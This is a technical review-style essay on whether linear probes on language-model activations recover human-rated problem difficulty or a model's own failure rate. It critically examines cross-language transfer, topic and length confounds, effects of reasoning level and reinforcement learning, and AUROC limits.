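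Training a model to reason at length doesn't seem to make difficulty easier to read from its activations. Gjølbye and colleagues fitted probes at the final prompt token, with their pooled-model scale as the label, and found that the probes did no better on reasoning models than on matched models without that training.

### A check on held-out problems

Choosing the best layer and position inflates all these scores, but probably only a little. On 500 problems, the random error in a correlation of 0.88 is about 0.01, and probes on neighbouring layers and tokens make many of the same mistakes. Taking the best of about a hundred such probes should therefore add 0.01 to 0.02. The top three AMC models, at 0.884, 0.880 and 0.878, differ by less than the random error, so their order means very little.

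Lugoloobi and colleagues avoided this issue in their 2026 follow-up by scoring each chosen probe only once, on held-out problems. The correlation with human-rated difficulty was 0.85 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 0.87 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and 0.83 or 0.84 for GPT-OSS-20B, depending on the reasoning setting.

For the two Qwen models, these scores are higher than in the first study, where the base and chat versions of the smaller model scored 0.82 and 0.83 and both versions of the larger one scored 0.84. The follow-up fitted its probes to 640 problems instead of 400, which may have raised the scores more than the stricter procedure lowered them. Lucky selection therefore can't explain the main result. However, the follow-up included no model with more than 20 billion parameters, so the highest score, 0.88, is still supported only by cross-validation.

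### Layers and token positions

Lugoloobi and Russell report that the best probes use middle layers and the final token, but their three best AMC probes only partly fit that description. The probe for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, uses layer 38 of 80. The two probes for 72-billion-parameter Qwen models use layers 61 and 74 of 80, well past the middle, and one of them uses the second-to-last token.

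The best token position also varies with the type of problem. Half of the best Codeforces probes use the final token, and all use one of the last five. The best probes for the two mathematics datasets are spread over the last sixteen tokens. Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models encode coding difficulty more strongly near the end of the prompt.

That conclusion relies on the location of the single best probe. If a dozen layers and tokens give almost the same score, which one comes first is a matter of chance, and its location is weak evidence of where the information is strongest. There is some evidence that the scores are this close. Ishraq and colleagues used probes to predict the length of a model's reasoning, and could do so from every layer of the four models they tested. Their probes for the four models also ranked problems almost identically (pairwise correlations were at least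 0.926), so the choice of model mattered little.

Lee and colleagues found that difficulty can still be read from the last layer. Their probes there had correlations with the DeepMath difficulty levels of 0.85 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 0.87 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 0.82 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Much of this correlation disappears after controls for topic, prompt length and the model's uncertainty about its first token.

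### From DeepMath to MATH

GPT-4o assigned the DeepMath levels, so these correlations measure agreement with a language model's ratings, which can be far off. *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (2025) compared GPT-4o's ratings of competitive programming problems with the official grades and found that GPT-4o frequently rated "Hard" problems as "Easy". The DeepMath levels do reflect difficulty to some extent, since Lee and colleagues found that several models solved fewer problems as the level rose.

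MATH provides a better test because people assigned its levels. Lee and colleagues applied their DeepMath probes, without retraining, to MATH500, a selection of 500 MATH problems. The correlations were much lower:

| Model | DeepMath | MATH500 | Average prediction, MATH level 1 | Average prediction, MATH level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.85 | 0.47 | 2.33 | 4.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.82 | 0.41 | 3.23 | 4.40 |
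| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.87 | 0.25 | 3.26 | 3.85 |

The probes' average predicted difficulty rises with each level from 1 to 5 in all three models, but the probes are poor at ranking individual problems. Given two problems, the Qwen probe picks the harder one 70% of the time and the DeepSeek probe 60% of the time.

Part of the drop probably comes from differences between the datasets. Most DeepMath problems are at level 5 or above, while the average predictions for MATH500 all fall below 5, in the range where the probes had the fewest training examples. MATH500 also seems to cover a narrower range of difficulty, which lowers a correlation even if the probe's errors stay the same size. The two sets of levels also come from different judges with different standards.

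Lee and colleagues do not report how well a probe fitted to MATH levels would do on the same 500 problems. If it reached 0.8, most of the drop would come from changing datasets. If it reached only 0.5, MATH levels would be hard to read from activations, and the transferred probe would already be close to the best achievable result.

The DeepSeek model has the best score on DeepMath and the worst on MATH500. Lee and colleagues suggest that its reasoning training compressed the difficulty-related variation in its activations. The predictions for this model are close together, with only 0.6 between the averages for levels 1 and 5. But a Spearman correlation depends only on order, so compression lowers it only if the random variation in the predictions shrinks less than the differences due to difficulty. The high DeepMath score also makes a general loss of difficulty information unlikely.

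### Readings while the model writes its answer

Lee and colleagues also used their probe on activations from partway through an answer. They collected complete responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cut them off at 0%, 25%, 50% and 75% of their length, and compared the readings with those for the full response. The average reading hardly changed up to 75%, and harder problems kept higher readings throughout. At 100% the average fell sharply. They attribute this to the model having solved the problem by then, with no difficulty remaining.

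This may be right, but the final position also differs from the others because the text ends there. A probe fitted to the last token of prompts might give a low reading at the end of any finished text, whether or not the text solves a problem. Comparing correct answers with wrong ones, or with finished texts on other subjects, would help separate the two explanations. The readings also vary from token to token. On one level 9 problem, they fluctuated around 9 as the model wrote and tended to be higher on numbers.

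### The same problems in 21 languages

A probe that works only on English problems might depend on English words that happen to be common in hard problems. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, tested this by having GPT-5.1 translate the AMC set into 20 other languages. They fitted a probe on about 3,000 problems in one language and tested it on about 1,000 different problems, in that language and in every other. The split was the same for every language, so no test problem appeared in a probe's training data in any language.

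The probes transferred well between languages. The correlations and best layers in the table are averages over languages or pairs of languages. The last column is the correlation in a new language when the probe is applied at the layer that was best for the language it was trained on.

| Model (number of layers) | Same language | Best layer | New language | Best layer | New language, at the same-language best layer |
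|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (32) | 0.82 | 30 | 0.78 | 16 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (28) | 0.81 | 23 | 0.77 | 9 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.2-1B (16) | 0.80 | 12 | 0.76 | 6 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-8B (36) | 0.85 | 14 | 0.78 | 9 | 0.67 |

These scores are somewhat too high because Civelli and colleagues chose the best layer and the penalty using the test problems. *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026) uses similar probes to predict whether a document is relevant to a query. It treats scores from a layer chosen on test data only as an upper bound, and separately reports scores from a layer chosen on validation data.

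In all four models, probes transferred best to a new language in earlier layers. Civelli and colleagues interpret this as the model first forming a representation of difficulty that all languages share, which later layers refine into a form specific to each language. This would fit other findings that language models represent concepts abstractly in their middle layers and in a particular language closer to the output.

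The evidence for the first stage is good. A probe fitted in one language, at an early or middle layer, ranks problems in a second language almost as well as a probe fitted in the second. The decline in transfer at later layers also looks real, at least in the larger models. In those layers, the languages must differ in how the activations vary from problem to problem, because a constant shift between languages would not change the ranking. If switching from Italian to Japanese added the same vector d to every activation, the prediction would become w·(h + d) = w·h + w·d, and w·d is the same for every problem.

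The evidence that later layers refine the difficulty signal is much weaker. When Civelli and colleagues moved the same-language probes to the earlier layer that was best for transfer, the correlation fell by only 0.007 to 0.015. That is about the size of the random error with 1,000 test problems, and the drop can't be negative because it is measured from the highest score on those same problems. The results for the 21 languages also aren't independent, since they share the same test problems. Same-language probes are therefore nearly as accurate at the earlier layer, even in Llama-3.1-8B, where the two layers are as far apart as 16 and 30. In Qwen3-8B, even the best same-language layer is in the first half of the network.

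Later layers also keep much of the information about difficulty that the languages share, since probes on them reach correlations of 0.58 to 0.71 in a new language. Civelli and colleagues called this transfer "poor" in an early version of the paper and "weaker" in the published version, and "weaker" fits these correlations better.

Successful transfer shows that the probes don't depend on the vocabulary of one language. Civelli and colleagues also conclude that difficulty is a high-level internal signal rather than a by-product of surface features of language. But a probe that relied on a problem's formulas, numbers or topic would transfer just as well, because translation preserves them.

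## Whether probes recover human ratings better than the model's own failures

Lugoloobi and Russell concluded in 2025 that language models encode human difficulty ratings much better than difficulty estimated from language models' scores. Their best probe had a Spearman correlation of 0.88 with human-rated difficulty on AMC problems. On GSM8K, where the labels come from the scores of other models, the best probe reached only 0.58. The gap was at least 0.29 in every model they tested on both datasets.

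### Why the AMC and GSM8K scores cannot settle the question

The gap between AMC and GSM8K may not come from the source of the labels, because the two datasets also contain different problems. Codeforces ratings come from human contestants, yet for some models the probes score almost as low on Codeforces as on GSM8K. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the scores are 0.868 on AMC, 0.585 on Codeforces and 0.540 on GSM8K.

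The two datasets also differ in their range of difficulty, since GSM8K is all school arithmetic and the AMC set covers many different contests. If GSM8K had 38% of the AMC set's spread in difficulty, and a probe made errors of the same size on both, its correlation would fall from 0.88 on the AMC set to 0.58 on GSM8K. The labels don't show the true ratio, because each dataset has its own scale from 0 to 1.

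Lugoloobi and Russell considered noisy labels as an explanation, but preferred the explanation that models struggle to predict how difficult other models will find "the same problems". However, the two sets of labels covered different problems, and neither set records the probed model's own failures.

Probes can predict labels derived from a model's behaviour quite well. Ishraq and colleagues used four probes to predict the length of Qwen3.5-4B's reasoning on olympiad problems. All four performed about equally well (ρ between 0.77 and 0.79), although three used activations from a different model. This result makes it unlikely that activations reflect only human judgements, but reasoning length is not the same as failure.

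### Human ratings and success rates on the same problems

In their 2026 study, Lugoloobi and colleagues fitted both kinds of probe to the same AMC problems. They used each model's activations twice, once to predict the human rating and once to predict the model's own success rate. These are the Spearman correlations on held-out problems:

| Model | Attempts per problem | Human rating | Own success rate |
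|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 5 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 5 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 5 | 0.83 | 0.40 |

Probes recover the human ratings better than the model's own success rates in every row. This comparison removes differences in the problems and the mix of contests, but the two sets of labels still contain different amounts of random error. For the Qwen models, the error in the success rates should be small. With 50 attempts per problem and success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, a perfect probe would score 0.98, so random error explains little of the gap.

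Ties in the model's success rates could explain more of the gap. Suppose a model solves half of the problems every time and never solves the other half. Its success rates then take only two values, while a probe gives every problem a different number. Even a perfect probe could not score above 0.87 on these labels, because it would still rank problems that have the same label. If the probe's predictions and the underlying difficulty follow a joint normal distribution, a probe as accurate as the one that scored 0.87 on human ratings would score about 0.74 on these labels, or about 0.69 if the model solved 70% of the problems.

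Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 0.64, lower than either figure. The human ratings therefore seem easier to recover than the model's own failures, but in this extreme case the real advantage would be 0.05 to 0.10 instead of 0.23.

Success rates are probably less extreme than that. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) had two small models repeatedly complete partly finished solutions to MATH problems. He took 148 cases in which a model had succeeded in one, two or three of four attempts, and doubled the number of attempts to eight. In 55 of those cases, the model succeeded three to five times. Models do solve some problems about half the time, and a few attempts give a poor estimate of the success rate on those problems. A model with a true success rate of 0.5 has a 31% chance of getting at least three out of four attempts right.

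### Why the scores fall when GPT-OSS reasons for longer

As the reasoning level of GPT-OSS-20B rises, the probe's correlation with the model's success rate falls from 0.58 to 0.40, while the correlation with human ratings hardly changes. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning alters the model's representations and makes its success harder to read from them. But they took the activations before the model had done any reasoning, when the prompts at the three levels differed only in a short instruction that sets the level.

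The labels change far more than the prompts between reasoning effort levels. By majority vote over five attempts, GPT-OSS solves 60% of the AMC problems at low effort, 78% at medium and 84% at high. As it solves more problems on all five attempts, more labels are tied at the maximum value.

A rough calculation of this effect assumes again that the model solves each problem either always or never, and also that the probe is equally accurate at all three levels. If the probe scores 0.58 at the low level, the increase in solved problems alone would reduce its score to 0.51 at medium and 0.47 at high, compared with measured scores of 0.50 and 0.40. Random error from using only five attempts could explain some of the remaining difference. The score of a predictor that used only the words of the problem fell by a similar proportion, from 0.42 to 0.25, which no change in the activations could have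 caused.

Comparing reasoning models with ordinary ones leads to a similar conclusion. When Lugoloobi and colleagues used each model's own results as labels, probes did worse on a reasoning model. The AUROC was 0.84 on MATH and 0.78 on GSM8K for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but 0.74 and 0.64 for the version that imitates DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. However, the labels also differed between the two models.

Gjølbye and colleagues used the same pooled-model difficulty labels for reasoning and ordinary models, and their probes showed no general advantage for reasoning models. On programming problems, the gap in R² (the share of the variation in difficulty that the probe predicts) was close to zero within their six matched pairs, favouring the reasoning model in some and the ordinary model in others. Reasoning training had made these models much better at programming, but probes predicted pooled difficulty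 from their activations about as well as before.

### Predicting right and wrong answers

Lugoloobi and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether a majority vote over five attempts would be correct. For GPT-OSS-20B, they report that the average AUROC fell from 0.78 at low reasoning to 0.70 at medium and 0.64 at high. The results for each dataset are less uniform:

| Dataset | Test problems | Low | Medium | High |
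|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |
| Average of these three | | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| AMC (not in the average) | 2,975 | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 |

About four fifths of the fall in the average comes from AIME 2025. At high reasoning, GPT-OSS fails only two of those 30 problems, so the AUROC is based on just 56 pairs of one success and one failure. The probe's AUROC of 0.375 means it ordered 21 of those pairs correctly. AUROC did not fall on MATH, which has by far the largest test set.

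At high reasoning, MLP probes had an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for linear ones, but the whole gain depends on how the probes ranked the same two failures on AIME 2025. Although the MLP ordered 48 of the 56 AIME pairs correctly, it did worse than the linear probe on MATH and GSM8K, scoring 0.823 and 0.610. Lugoloobi and colleagues take the higher average as a sign that information about success is still present but has become nonlinear. The AMC set could have provided a better test, but the paper lists identical scores for the linear and MLP probes there, which is probably a copying error.

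Most of the reported advantage of predicting a single fixed answer instead of a majority vote also comes from AIME. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the average AUROC was 0.84 for the fixed answer and 0.76 for the majority vote. On MATH alone, the scores were 0.837 and 0.838.

The fall on AMC is larger than the random error in those scores, which is only about 0.01. The probe may have got worse because it had fewer failures to learn from, even if the activations contain the same information. GPT-OSS would fail about 250 of the 640 AMC training problems at low reasoning but only about 105 at high. The MATH training set has 6,000 problems and would contain nearly 500 failures even at high reasoning.

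On programming problems from LiveCodeBench, GPT-OSS's reasoning level made little difference to its accuracy or to the probe's performance. Across the three levels, the model solved 77%, 77% and 79% of the problems in at least one of five attempts, and the probe's AUROC was 0.71, 0.67 and 0.69. Weaker models were more predictable. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B solved only 14% of the problems, and its probe reached an AUROC of 0.91.

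Chance also limits these scores. Bulut notes that no predictor based only on the question can do better than ranking problems by their true success rates. If success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that ranking has an AUROC of 0.83 for a single attempt and 0.93 for a majority of five. To estimate the limit in practice, Bulut took 192,000 answers from DeepSeek-R1 and predicted whether each was correct from the model's other attempts at the same problem, which gave an AUROC of 0.873. A probe that scores 0.85 from the prompt alone may therefore have little room to improve.

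### Which label is more useful for predicting failure

A label can be easy to predict from a model's activations and still be a weak predictor of which problems the model will fail. Suppose human ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with a model's success rate, and a probe predicts the ratings with a correlation of 0.87. If the probe's errors are unrelated to success, its predictions will have a correlation of about 0.44 with the success rate, compared with 0.64 for a probe fitted directly to the success rate.

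This is roughly what Lugoloobi and colleagues found for GPT-OSS on AMC. At all three reasoning levels, the probe trained on the model's own success predicted majority-vote failures better than human ratings did. They compared it with the ratings themselves, so a probe's errors in predicting the ratings cannot explain the result.

The correlation between the probe's predictions and human ratings also fell in size, from about 0.65 to 0.45, as the reasoning level rose. Lugoloobi and colleagues interpret this as a growing difference between what the model finds hard and what people find hard. That is plausible, because longer reasoning lets the model solve many problems that people find hard. But noisier labels could also explain the drop, because they make the probe's predictions noisier and so less correlated with any other measure.

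They conclude that models have an internal representation of their own difficulty. Their comparison shows that the probe learned something about GPT-OSS that human ratings don't capture. But the probe was trained on 640 examples of what GPT-OSS gets right and wrong, and the same examples might have worked nearly as well with another model's activations. Ishraq and colleagues found that probes on three other models predicted Qwen's reasoning length as well as the probe on Qwen itself. A direct test would train probes on several models' activations to predict GPT-OSS's failures, and check whether the probe on GPT-OSS's own activations does best. Kadavath and colleagues ran a related test with retrained models in 2022 and found only a small advantage for a model's own predictor.

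### Reasoning length and human difficulty

A model's reasoning also tends to be longer on problems that people find harder. Lugoloobi and colleagues grouped GPT-OSS's answers to AMC problems by length and found that longer answers went with higher human difficulty and lower success rates. Both trends became stronger at higher reasoning levels. The researchers conclude that length reflects human difficulty more than the model's own risk of failure, because the model writes more on problems people find hard even when it can solve them reliably.

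The first half of that conclusion is hard to establish from these trends. If length followed the model's own difficulty, longer answers would also have lower success rates. Checking whether length still rises with human difficulty among problems the model solves on all five attempts could separate the two explanations, though the grouped results don't hold success fixed. But at the high level the model solves most of the problems, so a clear trend across the whole set is unlikely to come only from the ones it fails.

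Studies of human response times support a link between reasoning length and human effort on problems that models can mostly solve. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tests GPT-OSS-20B on 160 questions that ask for the best explanation of some facts. The model answered more than 80% correctly, and its reasoning length correlated at about 0.3 with the time people took.

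*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports correlations from 0.24 to 0.87 for the same model on six types of task, including arithmetic and logic.

Neither study found that the link grows stronger with more reasoning. In the first, the correlation was 0.34 at low effort and 0.30 at high effort, not a statistically significant difference. In Hu and Wang's study, the average correlation was almost identical at all three effort levels. Their test was weak, however, because the effort setting hardly changed how much the models wrote on arithmetic problems. Response time is also a different measure from the share of people who get a problem wrong.

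Length also increases with model difficulty. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that combines several kinds of thinking, the average number of tokens grew roughly exponentially with difficulty estimated from many models' scores. Similarly, in *OckBench* (2025), token use across nine settings of OpenAI's reasoning models generally rose as the success rate fell.

Human difficulty, model difficulty and reasoning length tend to rise together, so a probe trained on one will partly predict the others. For example, the linear classifiers in *Stop Before You Fail* (2025) used the last token of the question to separate problems a model would solve from those it would fail, but their signal also correlated with the reasoning effort a problem required.

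### Directions learned from trivia

If models have a general sense of whether they will succeed, a direction fitted to one kind of question should work on others. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested this with the difference-in-means direction that they had fitted to trivia questions. They applied it, without refitting, to five other sets of questions. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters:

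| Questions | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (new questions) | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Simple sums | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The direction works well on most factual questions and even on simple sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?", but it fails on word problems. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that success at recalling facts and success at mathematical reasoning may correspond to different directions in the activations.

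The transfer to other factual questions is good evidence that the direction captures more than the content of the trivia. The comparison was a classifier trained on text embeddings, which are vectors that a separate OpenAI model computes from a question's wording. This classifier did better than the activation direction on new trivia questions for five of the six models, but the direction did better for all six on questions about cities and notable people. The questions that some models answered with "I don't know" also tended to lie at the far "failure" end of the direction, so the direction may reflect something like confidence.

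The GSM8K result needs more caution, because the models solved only 11% to 44% of the problems and seem to have answered without working through them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 36%, while Lugoloobi and colleagues report 69% for a Qwen2.5 chat model with 1.5 billion parameters. The low AUROC may therefore reflect answers given without working on multi-step problems more than it reflects reasoning.

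Information about success on GSM8K is present in the activations, but along a different direction. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fitted the direction to GSM8K itself, a classifier based on it had an accuracy of 0.65 to 0.67, compared with 0.50 for the trivia direction. (This measure must give successes and failures equal weight, since most of the models' answers were wrong.)

Within mathematics, probes transfer better, at least for some models. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe on MATH that reached an AUROC of 0.72 on GSM8K, close to the 0.77 of a probe trained on GSM8K. The GSM8K probe reached 0.79 on MATH, compared with 0.85 for the MATH probe. For GPT-OSS at high reasoning effort, the gap on MATH was wider, with the GSM8K probe at 0.66 and the MATH probe at 0.86. A probe may therefore need refitting for a new set of problems, even within the same subject.

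### Changes during reinforcement learning

Lugoloobi and Russell also tracked their probes as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B learned to solve more problems through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method. During training, the model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and GRPO makes the better answers to each problem more likely.

The model was trained on 8,890 MATH problems from levels 3 to 5 and saved after each of 67 training steps. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2% at step 43. At every step, new probes were fitted to the AMC and GSM8K difficulty labels. The probes' AMC scores stayed stable or rose, especially in the middle layers. Their GSM8K scores fell across most early and middle layers, in places by as much as half.

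To check whether these changes were related to accuracy, they subtracted a straight-line trend over training from both the probe scores and the accuracy, then compared what remained. Steps with a better AMC probe tended to have higher accuracy (p < 0.001), but steps with a better GSM8K probe tended to have lower accuracy (p = 0.022).

These p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is. Each saved model differs from the previous one by a single training step, so the 67 points are not independent. Accuracy also peaked well before the end of training, so subtracting a straight-line trend leaves a curve behind. Two quantities that both rise quickly and then level off will therefore still appear related, even if neither affects the other. The probe results also come from one training run of one model, and a run with another random seed might give different results.

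Even if the pattern is real, it is weak evidence about the model's own failures. The GSM8K labels come from other models and stayed the same throughout training, so the falling score shows that this fixed ranking became harder to read from Qwen's activations, possibly because training on harder problems made the model treat most GSM8K problems alike. Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that difficulty estimates based on model performance become misaligned as models improve, but testing that would require measuring the model's success rate at each step and fitting a probe to it.

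### The 2025 and 2026 interpretations

In 2025, Lugoloobi and Russell described human difficulty ratings as a stable signal that reinforcement learning strengthens. In 2026, they and their coauthors Foster and Bankes warned that these ratings may increasingly misrepresent how hard problems are for models. The two views are compatible if "stable" means only that a probe can still recover the ratings as the model changes. Probes on GPT-OSS recover them about equally well at every reasoning level, and the GRPO run also supports this interpretation.

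The stability of human ratings is also a drawback, because they describe how students performed and do not change as a model improves. GPT-OSS solves many AMC problems at high reasoning that it fails at low reasoning, but the human ratings of those problems are the same.

The 2026 view has better support when the goal is to predict failure, because its evidence comes from the same problems and from the probed model's own results. The 2025 case against automated labels uses GSM8K labels that are as fixed as the human ones. Labels based on the model's own attempts can track its progress, but only if researchers collect new attempts whenever the model or its reasoning level changes.

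## Topic, length and wording as alternative explanations

Hard problems differ from easy ones in subject, vocabulary, length and source, so a probe could rank them well by identifying the kind of problem rather than its difficulty. The AMC set makes this shortcut easy because it mixes contests of very different levels. For example, a question about frosting cupcakes probably comes from one of the easier contests. When Lee and colleagues applied their DeepMath probe to GSM8K, it predicted low difficulty, as they expected, but the difference in style between school word problems and DeepMath problems could alone produce that result.

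### Word counts and prompt length

A simple baseline for a probe is a regression on the words of the problem. Lugoloobi and colleagues used TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which gives each problem one number for every word in the vocabulary. In its basic form, this number is the word's count in the problem multiplied by ln(N/n), where N is the number of problems and n is the number that contain the word. With 640 training problems, the multiplier is 0.69 for a word that occurs in half of them and 4.16 for a word that occurs in ten. The researchers dropped very common words such as "the", treated "triangle" and "triangles" as the same word, and fitted a ridge regression to the resulting numbers. An even simpler baseline used only the number of words in the prompt.

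These are the Spearman correlations on held-out AMC problems, given as ranges over two Qwen models and three reasoning levels of GPT-OSS:

| Predictor | Human rating | Own success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 0.83–0.87 | 0.40–0.64 |
| Word frequencies (TF-IDF) | 0.72–0.74 | 0.25–0.47 |
| Prompt length | 0.15 | 0.19–0.30 |

Length has a correlation of 0.15 with the human ratings, which corresponds to only about 2% of the variation in rank. Length is a better cue on MATH, where it predicts the success of the two Qwen models with an AUROC of about 0.7.

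Word frequencies explain much more. Predictions based on them have a correlation of 0.72 with the difficulty ratings. If predictions and ratings follow a joint normal distribution, this correlation corresponds to identifying the harder of two AMC problems about 76% of the time, compared with 84% for the best probe. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so word frequencies alone provide about three quarters of the probe's advantage over guessing.

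The word model predicts the language model's own success rate less well than it predicts human difficulty ratings. Random error in the labels lowers every predictor's correlation by roughly the same factor, so the fair comparison is the ratio of the word model's correlation to the probe's. That ratio is 83% to 89% for human ratings, but only 62% to 73% for success rates. Probes predict human ratings more accurately than success rates, but the words of the problem can account for a larger share of that accuracy.

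The probe could outperform the word model by identifying topics more accurately, so the margin between them doesn't measure how much the probe captures beyond topic. The word model, which uses TF-IDF, treats "how many ways" and "ordered triples" as unrelated unless its 640 training problems link them, while a language model has learned from a huge amount of text that both suggest a counting problem. Lack of training data isn't the word model's only disadvantage, however. On MATH, with 6,000 training problems, it predicted majority-vote success with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.78, still below the probes' 0.84 to 0.86.

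### Programming problems

On programming problems, word-frequency models come closer to matching the probes. For the three weaker language models that Lugoloobi and colleagues tested on LiveCodeBench, the word-frequency models had AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86, compared with 0.81 to 0.91 for the probes. LiveCodeBench collects its problems from several contest sites with different formats, so a problem's wording may indicate which site it came from and therefore how difficult it is likely to be.

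Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, tested whether prompt length could explain a probe's ability to predict correctness. Qwen3-4B-Instruct made a first attempt at each of 444 LiveCodeBench tasks and passed the tests on 40% of them. A probe on the last prompt token predicted which attempts would pass with an AUROC of 0.881. Di Cicco then used a regression to estimate how each of the activation's 2,560 entries varied with prompt length, subtracted that estimate, and refitted the probe. The AUROC fell only to 0.842, while length alone gave 0.657. More flexible models of length did no better.

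Length is therefore not the main source of this probe's success. But the tasks also differ in topic and official difficulty tier, and Di Cicco controlled for neither. The word models' scores on LiveCodeBench suggest that wording might predict much of the same outcome, although those scores come from other models and a different selection of tasks. Di Cicco also limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, so some programs may have failed because they needed more.

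### Holding topic fixed

Civelli and colleagues found that the probes transfer across languages, which is evidence against English wording as the explanation, but not against topic. Separating difficulty from topic requires comparing problems on the same topic or removing the effect of topic statistically.

Suppose three counting problems have levels 3, 4 and 5, and three topology problems have levels 7, 8 and 9. A probe predicts 4.5, 3 and 4.5 for the counting problems and 8.5, 7 and 8.5 for the topology problems. Over all six problems, the correlation between predictions and levels is 0.87. Subtracting each topic's average from its levels and predictions leaves levels of −1, 0 and 1 and predictions of 0.5, −1 and 0.5 in both topics, and the correlation between them is zero. The 0.87 therefore comes entirely from the probe predicting higher levels for topology than for counting.

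The correlation that remains after such a subtraction is called a partial correlation. For a single numerical control z, the formula is

r(x, y | z) = (r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

where r_xy is the ordinary correlation between x and y. Lee and colleagues calculated a rank version for their DeepMath probes. They controlled for topic, prompt length and the entropy of the model's probabilities for its first output token, which is high when the model is unsure how to begin.

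| Model | Probe and level | Same, with all three controls | Entropy and level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.18 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the probes capture information about difficulty beyond the model's uncertainty, because all three partial correlations are positive. For Qwen, however, little of the correlation remains after controlling for uncertainty.

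Topic must be responsible for most of the drop. Lee and colleagues also report the partial correlation between entropy and level with the probe held fixed. Putting that figure into the formula above shows that controlling for entropy alone would leave the probes' correlations at about 0.79, 0.84 and 0.82. Prompt length cannot explain the rest of the drop, because its correlation with the levels is only 0.00, 0.25 and 0.10.

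Those three length figures also make it risky to compare the models. The Qwen and DeepSeek models tokenize text almost identically, so prompt length should have nearly the same correlation with difficulty for both. The difference between 0.00 and 0.25 suggests that the results come from different sets of problems, or that the token count includes something other than the prompt.

Controlling for topic can also remove real information about difficulty, such as the fact that topology problems in the example are harder than counting problems. The partial correlation measures only whether the probe can find the harder of two problems on the same topic. Even that is hard to judge with the DeepMath labels. If GPT-4o relied heavily on topic when it assigned the levels, the differences within a topic would be mostly noise in its ratings, which no probe could predict.

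MATH offers a cleaner test, because its levels are relative to the subject. The easiest problems in each of its seven subjects have level 1 and the hardest have level 5, so knowing the subject barely helps to predict the level. Lee and colleagues applied their DeepMath probes to each subject separately, and the average correlations were 0.49 for Qwen, 0.22 for DeepSeek and 0.43 for Llama, almost the same as over all subjects together (0.47, 0.25 and 0.41). Subjects such as algebra are broad, so the correlations may still partly reflect narrower topics. But Qwen's probe, which lost the most on DeepMath, has the highest correlation here, and recognising the subject alone could not produce it.

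### A hard problem or an unlucky attempt

Every attempt at a problem starts from the same pre-generation activation, so a probe gives all the attempts the same score. The probe can estimate how often a model will solve the problem, such as 60% of the time, without predicting which attempts will succeed.

A predictor can have this limit and still reach a high AUROC. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with an agent, a language model that works through a task in many steps using software tools. The agent tried two programming tasks ten times each, solving one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run the failure rate of its task, 0.1 or 0.9, has an AUROC of 0.90, although it uses no information about a run except which task it belongs to. Of the 100 possible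 pairs of a failed run and a successful one, it orders 81 correctly and one wrongly, and the other 18 are ties between runs of the same task, which count as half.

Bulut expresses this as a weighted average:

AUROC = λ · AUROC_within + (1 − λ) · AUROC_between

λ is the share of pairs that come from the same problem. In the example, λ is 0.18, the score within problems is 0.5 and the score between problems is 0.99. When each problem has only one label, as with a majority vote or a greedy answer, λ is zero and the AUROC measures only how well the probe distinguishes between problems. A difficulty probe should do this, but it means that a probe that "predicts failure" before generation is estimating how likely the model is to fail, and cannot predict the outcome of a particular attempt.

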